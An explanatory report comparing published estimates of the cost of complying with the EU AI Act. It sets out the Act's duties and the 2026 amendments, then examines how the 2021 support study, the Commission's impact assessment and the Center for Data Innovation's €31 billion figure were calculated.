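# Estimates of the Cost of Complying with the EU AI Act

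## What the AI Act makes firms pay for, and how such costs are counted

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2028. Published estimates of its cost to business range from about €100 million a year to €31 billion over five years. Averaged per year, the larger figure is about sixty times the smaller. Most of the early estimates come from a single 2021 study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, written for the European Commission, the EU's executive. To compare the estimates, a reader has to know which duties apply to which firms and what each estimate covers.

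### Who owes the duties

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applications is a provider, and the employer that buys the program is a deployer.

The expensive duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification as examples. A provider in a listed area can still conclude that its system poses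 no significant risk, but it must then document that assessment and register the system.

The boundary of the high-risk category changed in 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed the proposal and adopted it as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, so machine builders' costs will probably mostly shift to that law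 rather than disappear. Estimates from before July 2026 use the older boundary, which affects their coverage, meaning the share of AI systems or AI spending they treat as high-risk.

### The duties that cost money

Before sale, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks and use training, validation and testing data that meet set quality criteria. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* lists the other requirements as technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider also needs a quality management system (QMS), the documented procedures by which a firm controls design, testing, records and monitoring. It must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and enter the system in an EU database. After sale, the provider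 must also pay to monitor how the system performs in use and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The Act requires less of deployers. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Since the Omnibus, they may reuse the relevant parts of an earlier data protection assessment.

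All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk of their systems. The Commission proposed removing this duty from firms, but Parliament refused, and the duty was kept in a weakened form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Providers must also still register systems they judge not to be high-risk, though the registration form is shorter. The savings the Commission published for the Omnibus are for its proposal, not the law as adopted.

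The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduced from the official text by the Future of Life Institute, gives smaller firms some relief. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may use a simplified form for the technical documentation and scale their quality management system (QMS) to their size. Small mid-caps, which are firms above the SME limit but with fewer than 750 employees, may do the same. Only SMEs with no partner or linked enterprises may also simplify elements of the QMS itself.

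### Internal control and notified bodies

The cost of a conformity assessment depends a good deal on who carries it out. Under internal control, the provider itself verifies that its QMS complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. The cost is mostly staff time. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to assess conformity, does the assessment. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the QMS and the technical documentation, and then keeps the QMS under surveillance. The provider pays a fee in addition to the cost of its own preparation.

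According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III use internal control alone, so they don't need a notified body. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official European technical norms that bring a presumption of compliance) or, where they exist, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on the QMS, and were still developing the rest. Unless more standards or common specifications are ready in time, biometrics providers will have to use a notified body.

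AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure in that product's own safety law. Where that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by a notified body by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The 2026 amendment clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require a notified body, so an estimate that includes a notified body's fee for every high-risk system overstates the cost. An estimate that counts the assessment only once may understate it, because a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

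### General-purpose models

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can do many different tasks, and firms can build it into many systems. Its provider has duties whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. According to Smuha, the provider must prepare technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, run adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

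The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a provider may contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, and that the Commission may also designate models as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold, so the number of firms with the extra duties is not fixed.

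A firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model is the provider of a high-risk system and pays those costs. The model's supplier must agree in writing with the firm on what information and technical access it will give.

### What applies in December 2026

The early cost estimates depend mainly on the high-risk duties, which do not apply yet. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

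| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated content; start of enforcement, including for GPAI models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems on the market before August 2026 |
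| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Before the Omnibus, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in two stages, in August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of standards, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

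A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An estimate that multiplies a unit cost by the number of high-risk systems in use would therefore be too high in the early years.

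### Kinds of cost

Substantive compliance costs are the costs of changing the system itself, such as improving its data, testing its robustness more, or adding an interface through which a person can stop it. Administrative burden is the cost of producing and keeping information, such as technical documentation, database entries and incident reports. Verification costs are the staff time or notified body's fee for the conformity assessment. These categories are hard to separate in practice. For example, a bias test is substantive work and its write-up is administrative, but the same engineer may do both in an afternoon. The distinction still matters because an estimate of administrative burden alone excludes the engineering work.

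Cost estimates also depend on the period they cover. Setting up a quality management system (QMS) is a one-off cost, while keeping it current is a recurring one. A first-year figure that includes the set-up will therefore be far higher than the annual average over five years.

Indirect costs, for which firms receive no invoice, include months lost before a product reaches the market, launches moved elsewhere or abandoned, and purchases that customers put off. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) conclude that overlapping duties often deter uptake and lengthen time to market. They think the burden may fall harder on domestic SMEs and start-ups than on multinational firms. But they attribute these effects to EU digital laws acting together, so the effects cannot be counted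 as costs of the AI Act alone. In the recitals of the 2026 regulation, the EU also acknowledges that delays to standards and national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

### The Standard Cost Model

For direct costs the usual tool is the Standard Cost Model. Dutch officials developed it in the early 2000s to measure paperwork, and the Commission uses a version of it. The model prices a legal duty as time multiplied by wage, frequency and number of cases, plus outside purchases. With a discount for work that firms would do anyway, it reads:

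Annual cost = N × f × (t × w + e) × (1 − b)

Here N is the number of cases, f the number of times a year the duty arises, t the hours it takes each time, w the hourly wage including overheads, and e the cost of any outside purchase, such as legal advice. The business-as-usual discount, b, is the share of the cost that the estimator subtracts because firms would do that work even without the law.

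A hypothetical duty requires firms to update the technical documentation of a CV-sorting tool twice a year. Each update takes 60 hours at €50 an hour, plus €1,000 for a lawyer, so two updates cost €8,000 a year. If a careful firm would have done a quarter of this work without the law, the discount is 25%, and the law adds €6,000 a year per system. For 500 such systems, the total is €3 million a year.

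The discount is the hardest of these inputs to check, since it describes what firms would do without the law. It also has a large effect on the invented total, which is €4 million with no discount and €1 million with a discount of 75%. A single average discount doesn't reflect the differences between firms. A medical device maker already runs a quality system under its own sector's law, and recital 81 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* page reproduces, allows such a firm to include the AI Act's elements in that system. A start-up with no written procedures may have almost nothing to subtract.

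The model suits paperwork better than engineering, because an official can time someone filling in a form. The time needed to make a system robust enough depends on the system and on how far it fell short to begin with, so the hours in an estimate of substantive costs are closer to expert guesses than to measurements.

### Per system, per firm, whole economy

Firms pay for documentation for each system, while a QMS is mainly a cost per firm, which the firm can spread over everything it sells. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a QMS costs €90,000 to set up and nothing to maintain, and that each system costs €6,000 a year, as in the example above. A firm with one system pays €96,000 in the first year. A firm with ten pays €150,000, or €15,000 per system.

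Neither figure gives a total for the economy without a count of firms as well as of systems. The same 500 systems produce these totals:

| | 500 firms with one system each | 50 firms with ten systems each |
|---|---|---|
| First year | €48 million | €7.5 million |
| Second year | €3 million | €3 million |
| Five years together | €60 million | €19.5 million |

Figures of €6,000 per system, €96,000 per firm and €60 million for the economy would all rest on the same set of assumptions. Multiplying the €96,000 by 500 systems would overstate the first-year total more than sixfold if ten systems shared each QMS.

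Real estimates may also lack a count of high-risk systems, in which case the estimator assumes what share is covered and applies it to all AI systems or all AI spending. If unit costs stay the same, the total is proportional to that share, so raising it from 5% to 15% triples the total. A provider may also recover part of its compliance cost by charging deployers more, and adding the provider's full outlay to the deployers' larger bills would count that part twice.

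## The 2021 support study: from €29,277 per system to a total for Europe

In April 2021 CEPS, ICF and Wavestone completed the study behind most of the early cost figures. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated the cost of making one AI system comply with the planned law, then scaled the result up to the European market. The work was done before the Commission published its draft Act, so the estimate covered five requirements from the Commission's White Paper, a consultation document of February 2020: training data, documentation and record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

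### The €170,000 reference unit

AI systems vary too much in size for one cost estimate to fit them all, so Renda and colleagues counted in reference AI units, each representing €170,000 of development cost. A system that costs €340,000 to build counts as two units and, on this method, needs twice as much compliance work as a one-unit system. To arrive at €170,000, they took a range of $100,000 to $300,000 for a custom system from the websites of firms that build AI for clients, chose $200,000 and converted it to euros.

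Price pages are weak evidence of what AI costs to develop, and the prices on these ones are also lower. The range from the marketing firm WebFX starts at $6,000. In *The AI Act*, a separate study of small firms' costs by Intellera Consulting, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) reproduce the price list of the software developer Azati. The project phases on that list add up to roughly $70,000 to $118,000. Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues also object that buyers of ready-made software usually pay a yearly subscription, which is a poor guide to its development cost.

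Renda and colleagues argue that the exact value hardly matters, because they asked experts to judge the compliance work for a system of that size and only the ratio of compliance cost to development cost enters the total. The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. At the study's ratio of 17.2%, a €20,000 system would need €3,444 of compliance work, less than the €5,000 the study allows for security testing alone.

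### €29,277 for each unit

The study uses the German government's version of the Standard Cost Model, which includes tables of standard times for easy, medium and complex activities. Renda and colleagues split each requirement into tasks, assigned each task a number of minutes and priced the time at €32 an hour. They then added the cost of fractions of staff posts and outside purchases.

| Requirement | Minutes | Cost of that time | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
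|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documentation and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

For human oversight, the 2021 support study allows 600 minutes for hiring staff, 540 for software upgrades and 480 for training, which comes to 27 hours, or €864. It adds €500 for software and €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's post. That post makes up 82% of the total, but the study includes it only as an example of what a firm might need. The study acknowledges that this requirement fits the standard tables badly, because nobody yet knew what kind of oversight would be sufficient or whether systems would need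 redesigning.

Nearly two thirds of the €29,277 consists of round sums: a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800), €5,000 for security testing and €500 for a purchase. The total is therefore less precise than it looks, even though the study counts time to the half-minute. The oversight table assigns the €500 to software, but the summary table assigns it to additional data. So the study has no separate budget for data, although its training-data table lists buying data as a likely expense. The tables also list design changes to make a system explainable and a possible redesign to make results reproducible, but give no price for either.

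The estimate for security testing may also be too low. Renda and colleagues list penetration tests (simulated attacks on the system) at €5,000 to €10,000, and about 30 hours of outside security experts at €200 an hour. They put the experts' fees at €5,000, though 30 hours at that rate would cost €6,000. Their total includes only €5,000 for security testing, perhaps because they meant the two items as alternatives. A firm that needed both would pay €11,000 to €16,000.

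The 2021 support study checked its estimates with businesses in a workshop and through a questionnaire, and describes them as averages for a normally efficient firm. The €29,277 figure may be about right for a system that already works much as the law requires, but it probably understates the cost for one that needs serious re-engineering.

The clearest objection was to the hourly wage of €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most of the experts at a later workshop called it too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues replied that the people who objected worked in richer member states. This addresses pay differences between countries, but not between an AI engineer and the average employee of a telecoms or publishing company. At €50 an hour, the unit cost would rise to about €42,700, or 25% of the reference unit, and every compliance total based on it would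 rise by 46%.

### Outside examination of a single product

The study estimates the cost of two procedures for conformity assessment by a notified body. In one, a type examination, the notified body reviews the documentation of one product and tests it. The firm first spends 150 hours on the technical file, at a cost of €4,800. That number of hours comes from an earlier evaluation of laptops. The notified body then charges €400 an hour for 16 hours of review and 19 hours of testing, and €300 an hour for 14 hours of auditing data and records. Its bill is €18,200, which brings the total to €23,000. If the product already needs an assessment under another law, Renda and colleagues halve the costs of the technical file and testing, and the total falls to €16,800.

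Both prices are lower than most of the prices the study compares them with. A quick French IT security certificate costs €25,000 to €35,000, a Dutch one costs about €40,000, and assessing a laptop costs €24,800. Workshop participants also expected testing to cost more at first because there was no common procedure for testing AI.

A bigger problem is that this procedure may hardly exist for software. Medical device experts told the team that notified bodies rarely if ever carry out type examinations of products containing software. It is nearly impossible to test software exhaustively, and a notified body that misses a harmful defect may be liable. Renda and colleagues accept that such an examination "does not seem feasible" at current levels of expertise, yet their European total assumes one for every unit. Most providers in the Annex III areas can also assess themselves and would not pay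 the fee.

### Setting up a quality management system

The other procedure centres on the firm's QMS. These costs are for a firm of 100 people with one product:

| | No QMS yet | QMS already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the QMS | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Audit of the QMS | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
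| Documentation of the QMS | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documentation and review of one product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
| One-off total | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The two column headings in the study's table are swapped, so anyone copying from it would attribute the higher cost to firms that already have a QMS. The accompanying text has them the right way round.

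Nearly all these numbers come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 people bringing one medical device to market. Renda and colleagues justify the choice by arguing that medical devices already contain AI software and carry comparable risks. They also presented his estimates at a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded judged them the most realistic. That gives the estimates some support, but the group was very small. A company selling CV-sorting software also has a different product and usually an easier assessment. If it assesses itself, it can leave out the audits and the notified body's review, which lowers the one-off total for a firm without a QMS to between €124,900 and €224,900.

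The yearly €71,400 consists of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee who keeps the system up to date. Renda and colleagues write that this upkeep is indistinguishable from normal practice for a firm with an existing QMS, but their table still includes the €62,400 in such a firm's costs.

For smaller firms, the support study treats half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed and lets the other half vary with the number of staff. A firm of 50 people without a QMS would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, including the costs for its one product. With a QMS it would pay €159,000 to €202,000, or roughly €97,000 to €140,000 if upkeep is left out, as the study's reasoning suggests. Because the formula treats the full-time employee as a fixed cost, even a firm of five without a QMS would pay €172,000 to €244,000 in the first year. A firm that small would more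 likely give the job to someone part-time or outsource it.

### From one unit to the European market

To get a European total, Renda and colleagues divided forecast spending on AI by €170,000 and multiplied the resulting number of units by €29,277. They used two market forecasts, a lower one from Allied Market Research (2018) and a higher one from Grand View Research (2020), and assumed that the EU accounts for 22% of the world market. For 2025 the steps are:

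| | Lower forecast | Higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU spending on AI | €31.7 billion | €66.3 billion |
| Reference AI units | 186,000 | 390,000 |
| Compliance cost if the law covered all AI | €5.5 billion | €11.4 billion |
| After the business-as-usual discount | €3.5 billion | €7.3 billion |
| At 10% coverage | €347 million | €726 million |
| With conformity assessment added | not given | €1.5 billion |

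The forecasts are an unreliable basis for the total. The higher forecast for 2020 is three times the lower, even though that year had already ended when the study came out. Renda and colleagues thought the higher forecast more likely because it took account of the shift to digital services during the pandemic, but they kept the lower one in case that shift proved temporary.

Using market value also requires the strong assumption that developers break even, so that what customers pay equals what development cost. This often fails for software, because extra copies cost little to make. A developer that sells one program to 1,000 customers at €50,000 each takes in €50 million. The method counts this as 294 units, with €8.6 million of compliance costs, although there is only one program to document and test. Pellegrino and colleagues add that both market forecasts include professional and customer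 services, and one also includes hardware, all of which have little to do with compliance work. Using market value therefore probably makes the study overstate the cost, perhaps by a lot.

A smaller problem may instead make the total too low. Renda and colleagues call the €29,277 an annual cost but multiply it only by the number of systems developed in each year. If the cost does recur, each year's total should also include systems from earlier years.

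The study bases its business-as-usual discount on each sector's data intensity, an index of how heavily the sector uses data. Renda and colleagues assume that the IT sector, which scores highest, avoids 50% of the cost, and that other sectors avoid less in proportion to their scores. Transport, with about a ninth of IT's score, avoids 5.6%. Across the economy, this gives a discount of 9%.

They then assume that the other sectors learn quickly and catch up, which raises the discount to 36% by 2025. Most of the final discount therefore comes from this assumption. If the discount stayed at 9%, the 2025 cost at 10% coverage would be about €500 million to €1 billion. Renda and colleagues argue that firms used to handling data also know the rules on data, and that firms need time to learn new duties. Both points are reasonable, but the index is a poor measure of readiness for this law. It ranks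 hotels and restaurants ahead of healthcare, where many firms already work under medical device rules. Renda and colleagues also give no source for the 50% ceiling.

The 10% share of AI that counts as high-risk is also an assumption. Renda and colleagues write that the true share is unknown and depends on the legal definition, and that firms may avoid regulated uses to save money. Each additional percentage point adds €35 million to €73 million to the 2025 compliance cost.

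The last step, conformity assessment, adds €727 million to the higher forecast. This assumes that every high-risk unit goes through a type examination, at €16,800 for 70% of units and €23,000 for the rest. About €606 million of the €727 million would be notified bodies' fees. If every provider assessed itself, the total of €1.5 billion would fall to roughly €850 million.

Renda and colleagues expected the law to take effect in 2022. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so the 2025 figures are for a year in which no firm had to meet those duties.

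### Costs outside the total

The €1.5 billion excludes the cost of setting up a QMS, because the study had no estimate of how many firms would choose that procedure. Yet the Act requires every provider of high-risk systems to have one. On Cobbaert's figures, every 1,000 firms of 100 people that start without a QMS would add €180 million to €293 million in one-off costs, not including documentation and review for their individual products.

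Renda and colleagues also left out legal and consultancy fees, because these vary with a firm's size, preferences and in-house expertise, and because nobody could yet say how many hours of advice a system would need. Industry participants disagreed and wanted legal costs added to each requirement. The team collected hourly rates ranging from €250 to €1,600, so 40 hours of advice would cost between €10,000 and €64,000. The upper figure is more than twice the €29,277 unit cost. The estimate also excludes delayed market entry, though Renda and colleagues call it a major opportunity cost.

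The study has no separate cost item for reporting serious incidents or monitoring systems after sale, both of which the Act requires of providers. The closest items are a tenth of a data scientist's time for human oversight, which might include watching for malfunctions, and 30 hours for answering customers' queries. The study has no separate item for risk management either. Pellegrino and colleagues think this omission probably makes the study underestimate actual costs, but they leave risk management out of their own figures to keep the two studies comparable.

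### The same method applied to one firm

Pellegrino and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical AI provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. Dividing revenue by €170,000 gives 136 units, which at €29,277 each cost about €4 million a year. This is 17% of revenue, or the work of 71 full-time employees, nearly half the staff. The calculation treats everything the firm sells as high-risk AI, which makes it a worst case.

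They then replaced revenue with spending on research and development, which they set at 15% of revenue. This cut the cost by 85%, to €611,000. If research and development spending were also 15% of revenue across the European market, the study's €726 million would fall to about €109 million.

A third calculation does not use the reference unit. It reaches a total of €301,200 by adding €146,400 for software subscriptions, €138,000 for compliance work (4% of research and development spending) and €16,800 for a conformity assessment. Its inputs are no better supported than those of the 2021 study. The 4% is the middle of a range that Pellegrino and colleagues attribute to "evidence collected", which they do not show. They also count €71,400 as the subscription for a QMS platform, although in the 2021 study that sum is an employee's pay plus an annual audit. For their lowest figure, €229,444,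 they assume that European Digital Innovation Hubs, a publicly funded network that helps small firms adopt new technology, would do part of the work for free. The firm would save about €72,000, but the public budget would have to cover the hubs' costs.

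## Two readings of one study: the Commission's €500 million and the €31 billion claim

The European Commission and Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, both used the 2021 support study to estimate compliance costs for the whole economy, and reached very different totals. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the draft Act in April, put firms' costs at €100 million to €500 million in 2025. In July, Mueller put them at €10.9 billion for the same year and €31 billion for 2021 to 2025. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes as pro-industry. Both estimates start from the study's figure of €29,277 per reference AI unit, so a reader can check each step that separates them.

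### How the Commission reached €500 million

The Commission kept three of the study's five cost items: training data, documentation and information for users. It dropped the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a firm has to make sure its product works anyway. It also assigned the €7,764 for human oversight to deployers and left it out of the total. The remaining steps involve some generous rounding:

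| Step | Commission's figure | Same step without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Three remaining items, per system | around €10,000 | €10,780 |
| After a cut of about a third for existing practice | €6,000–7,000 | €6,859 |
| Share of the €170,000 development cost | 4–5% | 3.5–4.1% |
| Applied to €65 billion of AI investment | about €3 billion | €2.3–2.7 billion |
| At 5–15% coverage | €100–500 million | €115–401 million |

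The last three entries on the right start from €6,000 to €7,000. Rounding adds about €100 million to the top of the range, which makes the Commission's figure slightly less favourable to its own proposal. The €65 billion is also the higher of the study's two market forecasts. Using the lower one would roughly halve the result.

The Commission's treatment of existing practice has the opposite effect, because it discounts the same thing twice. The business-as-usual discount that Renda and colleagues calculated for 2025 applies to all five items together. It removes €10,648 from the €29,277, almost exactly the amount that the Commission had already removed by dropping robustness. If firms do all the robustness work anyway, that alone accounts for the study's whole discount, leaving nothing to take off the other three items. The Commission argues, plausibly, that firms also do some of the data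 and documentation work unprompted, but it has no separate estimate of how much.

Without the second cut, the Commission's method gives €206 million to €618 million. Keeping robustness in the calculation and applying the study's discount once, to everything except human oversight, gives €262 million to €785 million.

Robustness was dropped on the grounds that firms would do the work anyway, but that applies to only a small part of the item. A firm needs its CV-sorting tool to be accurate in order to sell it, but the study allots only 1,205 minutes to accuracy, worth €643. Most of the €10,733 is for tests against manipulated inputs, external security testing and a twentieth of a data scientist's post. Many firms sell software without doing all of that. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if firms did this work anyway, there would be no need for the law. A Commission spokesperson replied that safety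 and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". That is a fair defence of the law, but it implies that some firms do not do the work now, and their costs belong in the estimate.

Leaving out human oversight is harder to justify in a total for the whole economy. The Commission writes a few pages later that it makes no economic difference whether a duty falls on the developer or the user. It puts oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each deployer. If each unit had one deployer, the study's oversight figure of €7,764 would add roughly €150 million to €450 million to the 2025 total, about doubling it. If 50 employers bought the same CV-sorting tool, they would together pay €250,000 to €400,000 a year to oversee it.

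### Verification, and the missing quality management systems

The Commission adds about €100 million for verification. This covers a notified body's review of the documentation, at €3,000 to €7,500 per product, for 5% of AI systems. Only AI in regulated products and remote biometric identification would need that review. The study estimated €727 million for 2025 because it assumed that a notified body would review every high-risk system. The Commission's narrower scope is much closer to what the Act requires, though its €100 million leaves out the audits of firms' quality management systems and the staff time of providers that assess themselves.

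The Commission leaves out the cost of setting up a quality management system. It reasons that firms whose products already go through outside assessment have one, and that nobody would buy remote biometric identification from a firm without one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff extend the argument to most companies that make AI systems and call it "misleading" to count the cost.

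The assumption is sound for a medical device maker. But the Act requires a QMS of every provider of a high-risk system, including the many that assess themselves without a notified body. A start-up that sells exam-scoring software is in that group, and the Commission gives no reason to think it already has a QMS. Based on the study's figures for a firm of 100 people, 1,000 such firms would pay €115 million to €195 million in total to set up quality and information security systems, even without outside audits. That alone would exceed the low end of the Commission's range for all compliance costs. Without a count of such firms, it is reasonable to report this cost separately, but not to treat it as zero.

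Haataja and Bryson criticise both sides on this point in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (2021). Meeri Haataja heads the Finnish company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. They point out that the Commission takes its costs from the support study but excludes some categories, so readers have to treat the two documents as separate sources. They add that the Center for Data Innovation missed this.

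### Where the €31 billion comes from

*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) presents the €31 billion as an estimate based on the Commission's impact assessment, but the figure matches the highest series in the support study. In that series, Renda and colleagues assume full coverage, no discount and the higher market forecast. They give €2.7 billion in 2021, €3.8 billion in 2022, €5.5 billion in 2023, €7.9 billion in 2024 and €11.4 billion in 2025. The total is €31.3 billion, which includes costs for 2021, when the Act was still a draft.

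CEPS defended its study in a September rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which says Mueller probably multiplied the study's 17% by all AI investment. That gives €30.9 billion, so both calculations round to €31 billion, though neither quite reproduces his €10.9 billion for 2025. The legal news service DataGuidance also reported the 17% as a share of total AI investment costs.

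The table shows how the five-year total changes with each assumption, in billions of euros.

| Coverage and discount | Higher market forecast | Lower market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, no discount | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| All AI, with discount | 24.2 | 10.4 |
| 35% of AI, no discount | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| 35% of AI, with discount | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 10% of AI, no discount | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% of AI, with discount | 2.4 | 1.0 |

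Coverage affects the total far more than the forecast or the discount does. Counting 10% of AI instead of all of it divides the total by ten, while changing the forecast divides it by 2.3 and applying the discount divides it by 1.3. None of these calculations includes a QMS or a conformity assessment. Mueller says in the ITIF article that his figure takes the cost of a QMS into account. That is true of his figure for small firms, discussed below, but the €31 billion is fully explained without that cost.

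The market forecasts deserve more suspicion than either side gave them. The Commission's goal was to reach €20 billion a year of AI investment over the decade (Haataja and Bryson, 2022, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*), but its cost estimate assumes €65 billion in 2025. More recently, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who directs the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, put the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5% in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), where the study had assumed 22%. At 7.5% of the same world forecast, the €31.3 billion would fall to €10.7 billion before any change in coverage, and the Commission's total would shrink in the same proportion. These comparisons are rough, because investment in AI differs from customers' spending on AI products, but both suggest that the higher forecast was too high for Europe.

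Mueller also claims, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, the press release for the report, that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. This does not follow from the 17% figure alone, because a buyer with a fixed budget who faced a 17.2% surcharge would get 14.7% less AI for the money. A fall of almost 20% requires a further assumption about how strongly investors react to cost, and it again treats all AI as high-risk.

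Mueller has a stronger case when he says that compliance costs leave out lost productivity and founders who move abroad. The UK Government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the support study's approach also misses costs passed on to consumers and effects on their trust. The Commission expects more trust to increase demand for AI, while Mueller sees no evidence that a lack of trust is holding back Europe's AI start-ups. Neither cost total includes a figure for these effects.

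### How much AI is high-risk

In its statement to Tech Monitor, the Commission mainly objected that the €31 billion estimate applies high-risk costs to all AI. Mueller replied that up to 35% of the European economy is exposed, that the 10% figure is arbitrary, and that the share will probably rise because regulators can add to the high-risk list.

Mueller's 35% is the combined share of economic output from education, finance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work and critical infrastructure. The figure does not overstate the weight of those sectors. On the support study's own weights, which combine output with AI adoption, they would bear at least 37% of the cost in 2025 if the law covered all AI. But the Act lists high-risk uses rather than whole sectors. CEPS gives the example of education, where only systems that assess students or decide who gets a place are high-risk.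 A university's timetabling software would count towards Mueller's 35% even though none of the main duties apply to it. The sector count also misses high-risk systems in other sectors, such as a CV-sorting tool used by a supermarket chain.

Even if the 35% were right, it would bring the €31.3 billion down to about €11 billion, or €8.5 billion after the discount, which would not support his headline.

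He is right, however, that the study's 10% is arbitrary, and the Commission's range has no better basis. The Commission wrote that it could not estimate costs precisely before legislators had settled the list, then reasoned, without citing data, that a category meant for exceptional cases should cover "no more than 5% to 15%" of applications. CEPS later defended its 10% as consistent with the Commission's range, but that range is also an assumption. CEPS did accept that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% figure.

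In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business AI systems under the draft rules. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not tell for the other 40%. In an earlier appliedAI survey, about a third of AI start-ups expected to be in the high-risk category. The start-ups were judging themselves, and the 106 systems were not a random sample. Both exercises counted systems or firms instead of spending, and both predate the exemption for systems in listed areas that pose no significant risk. Still, they suggest that 10% may be too low. With the higher forecast and the discount, the five-year total would be €4.4 billion if 18% were high-risk, and €14 billion if all the unclear cases were too.

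In December 2021, Mueller and the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz made a different argument that the Act would apply widely. The draft defined AI through a list of techniques that included "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" and statistical methods. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that this definition covered most software. In one example, a school uses a spreadsheet macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro would be a high-risk AI system because it helps to decide who gets a place.

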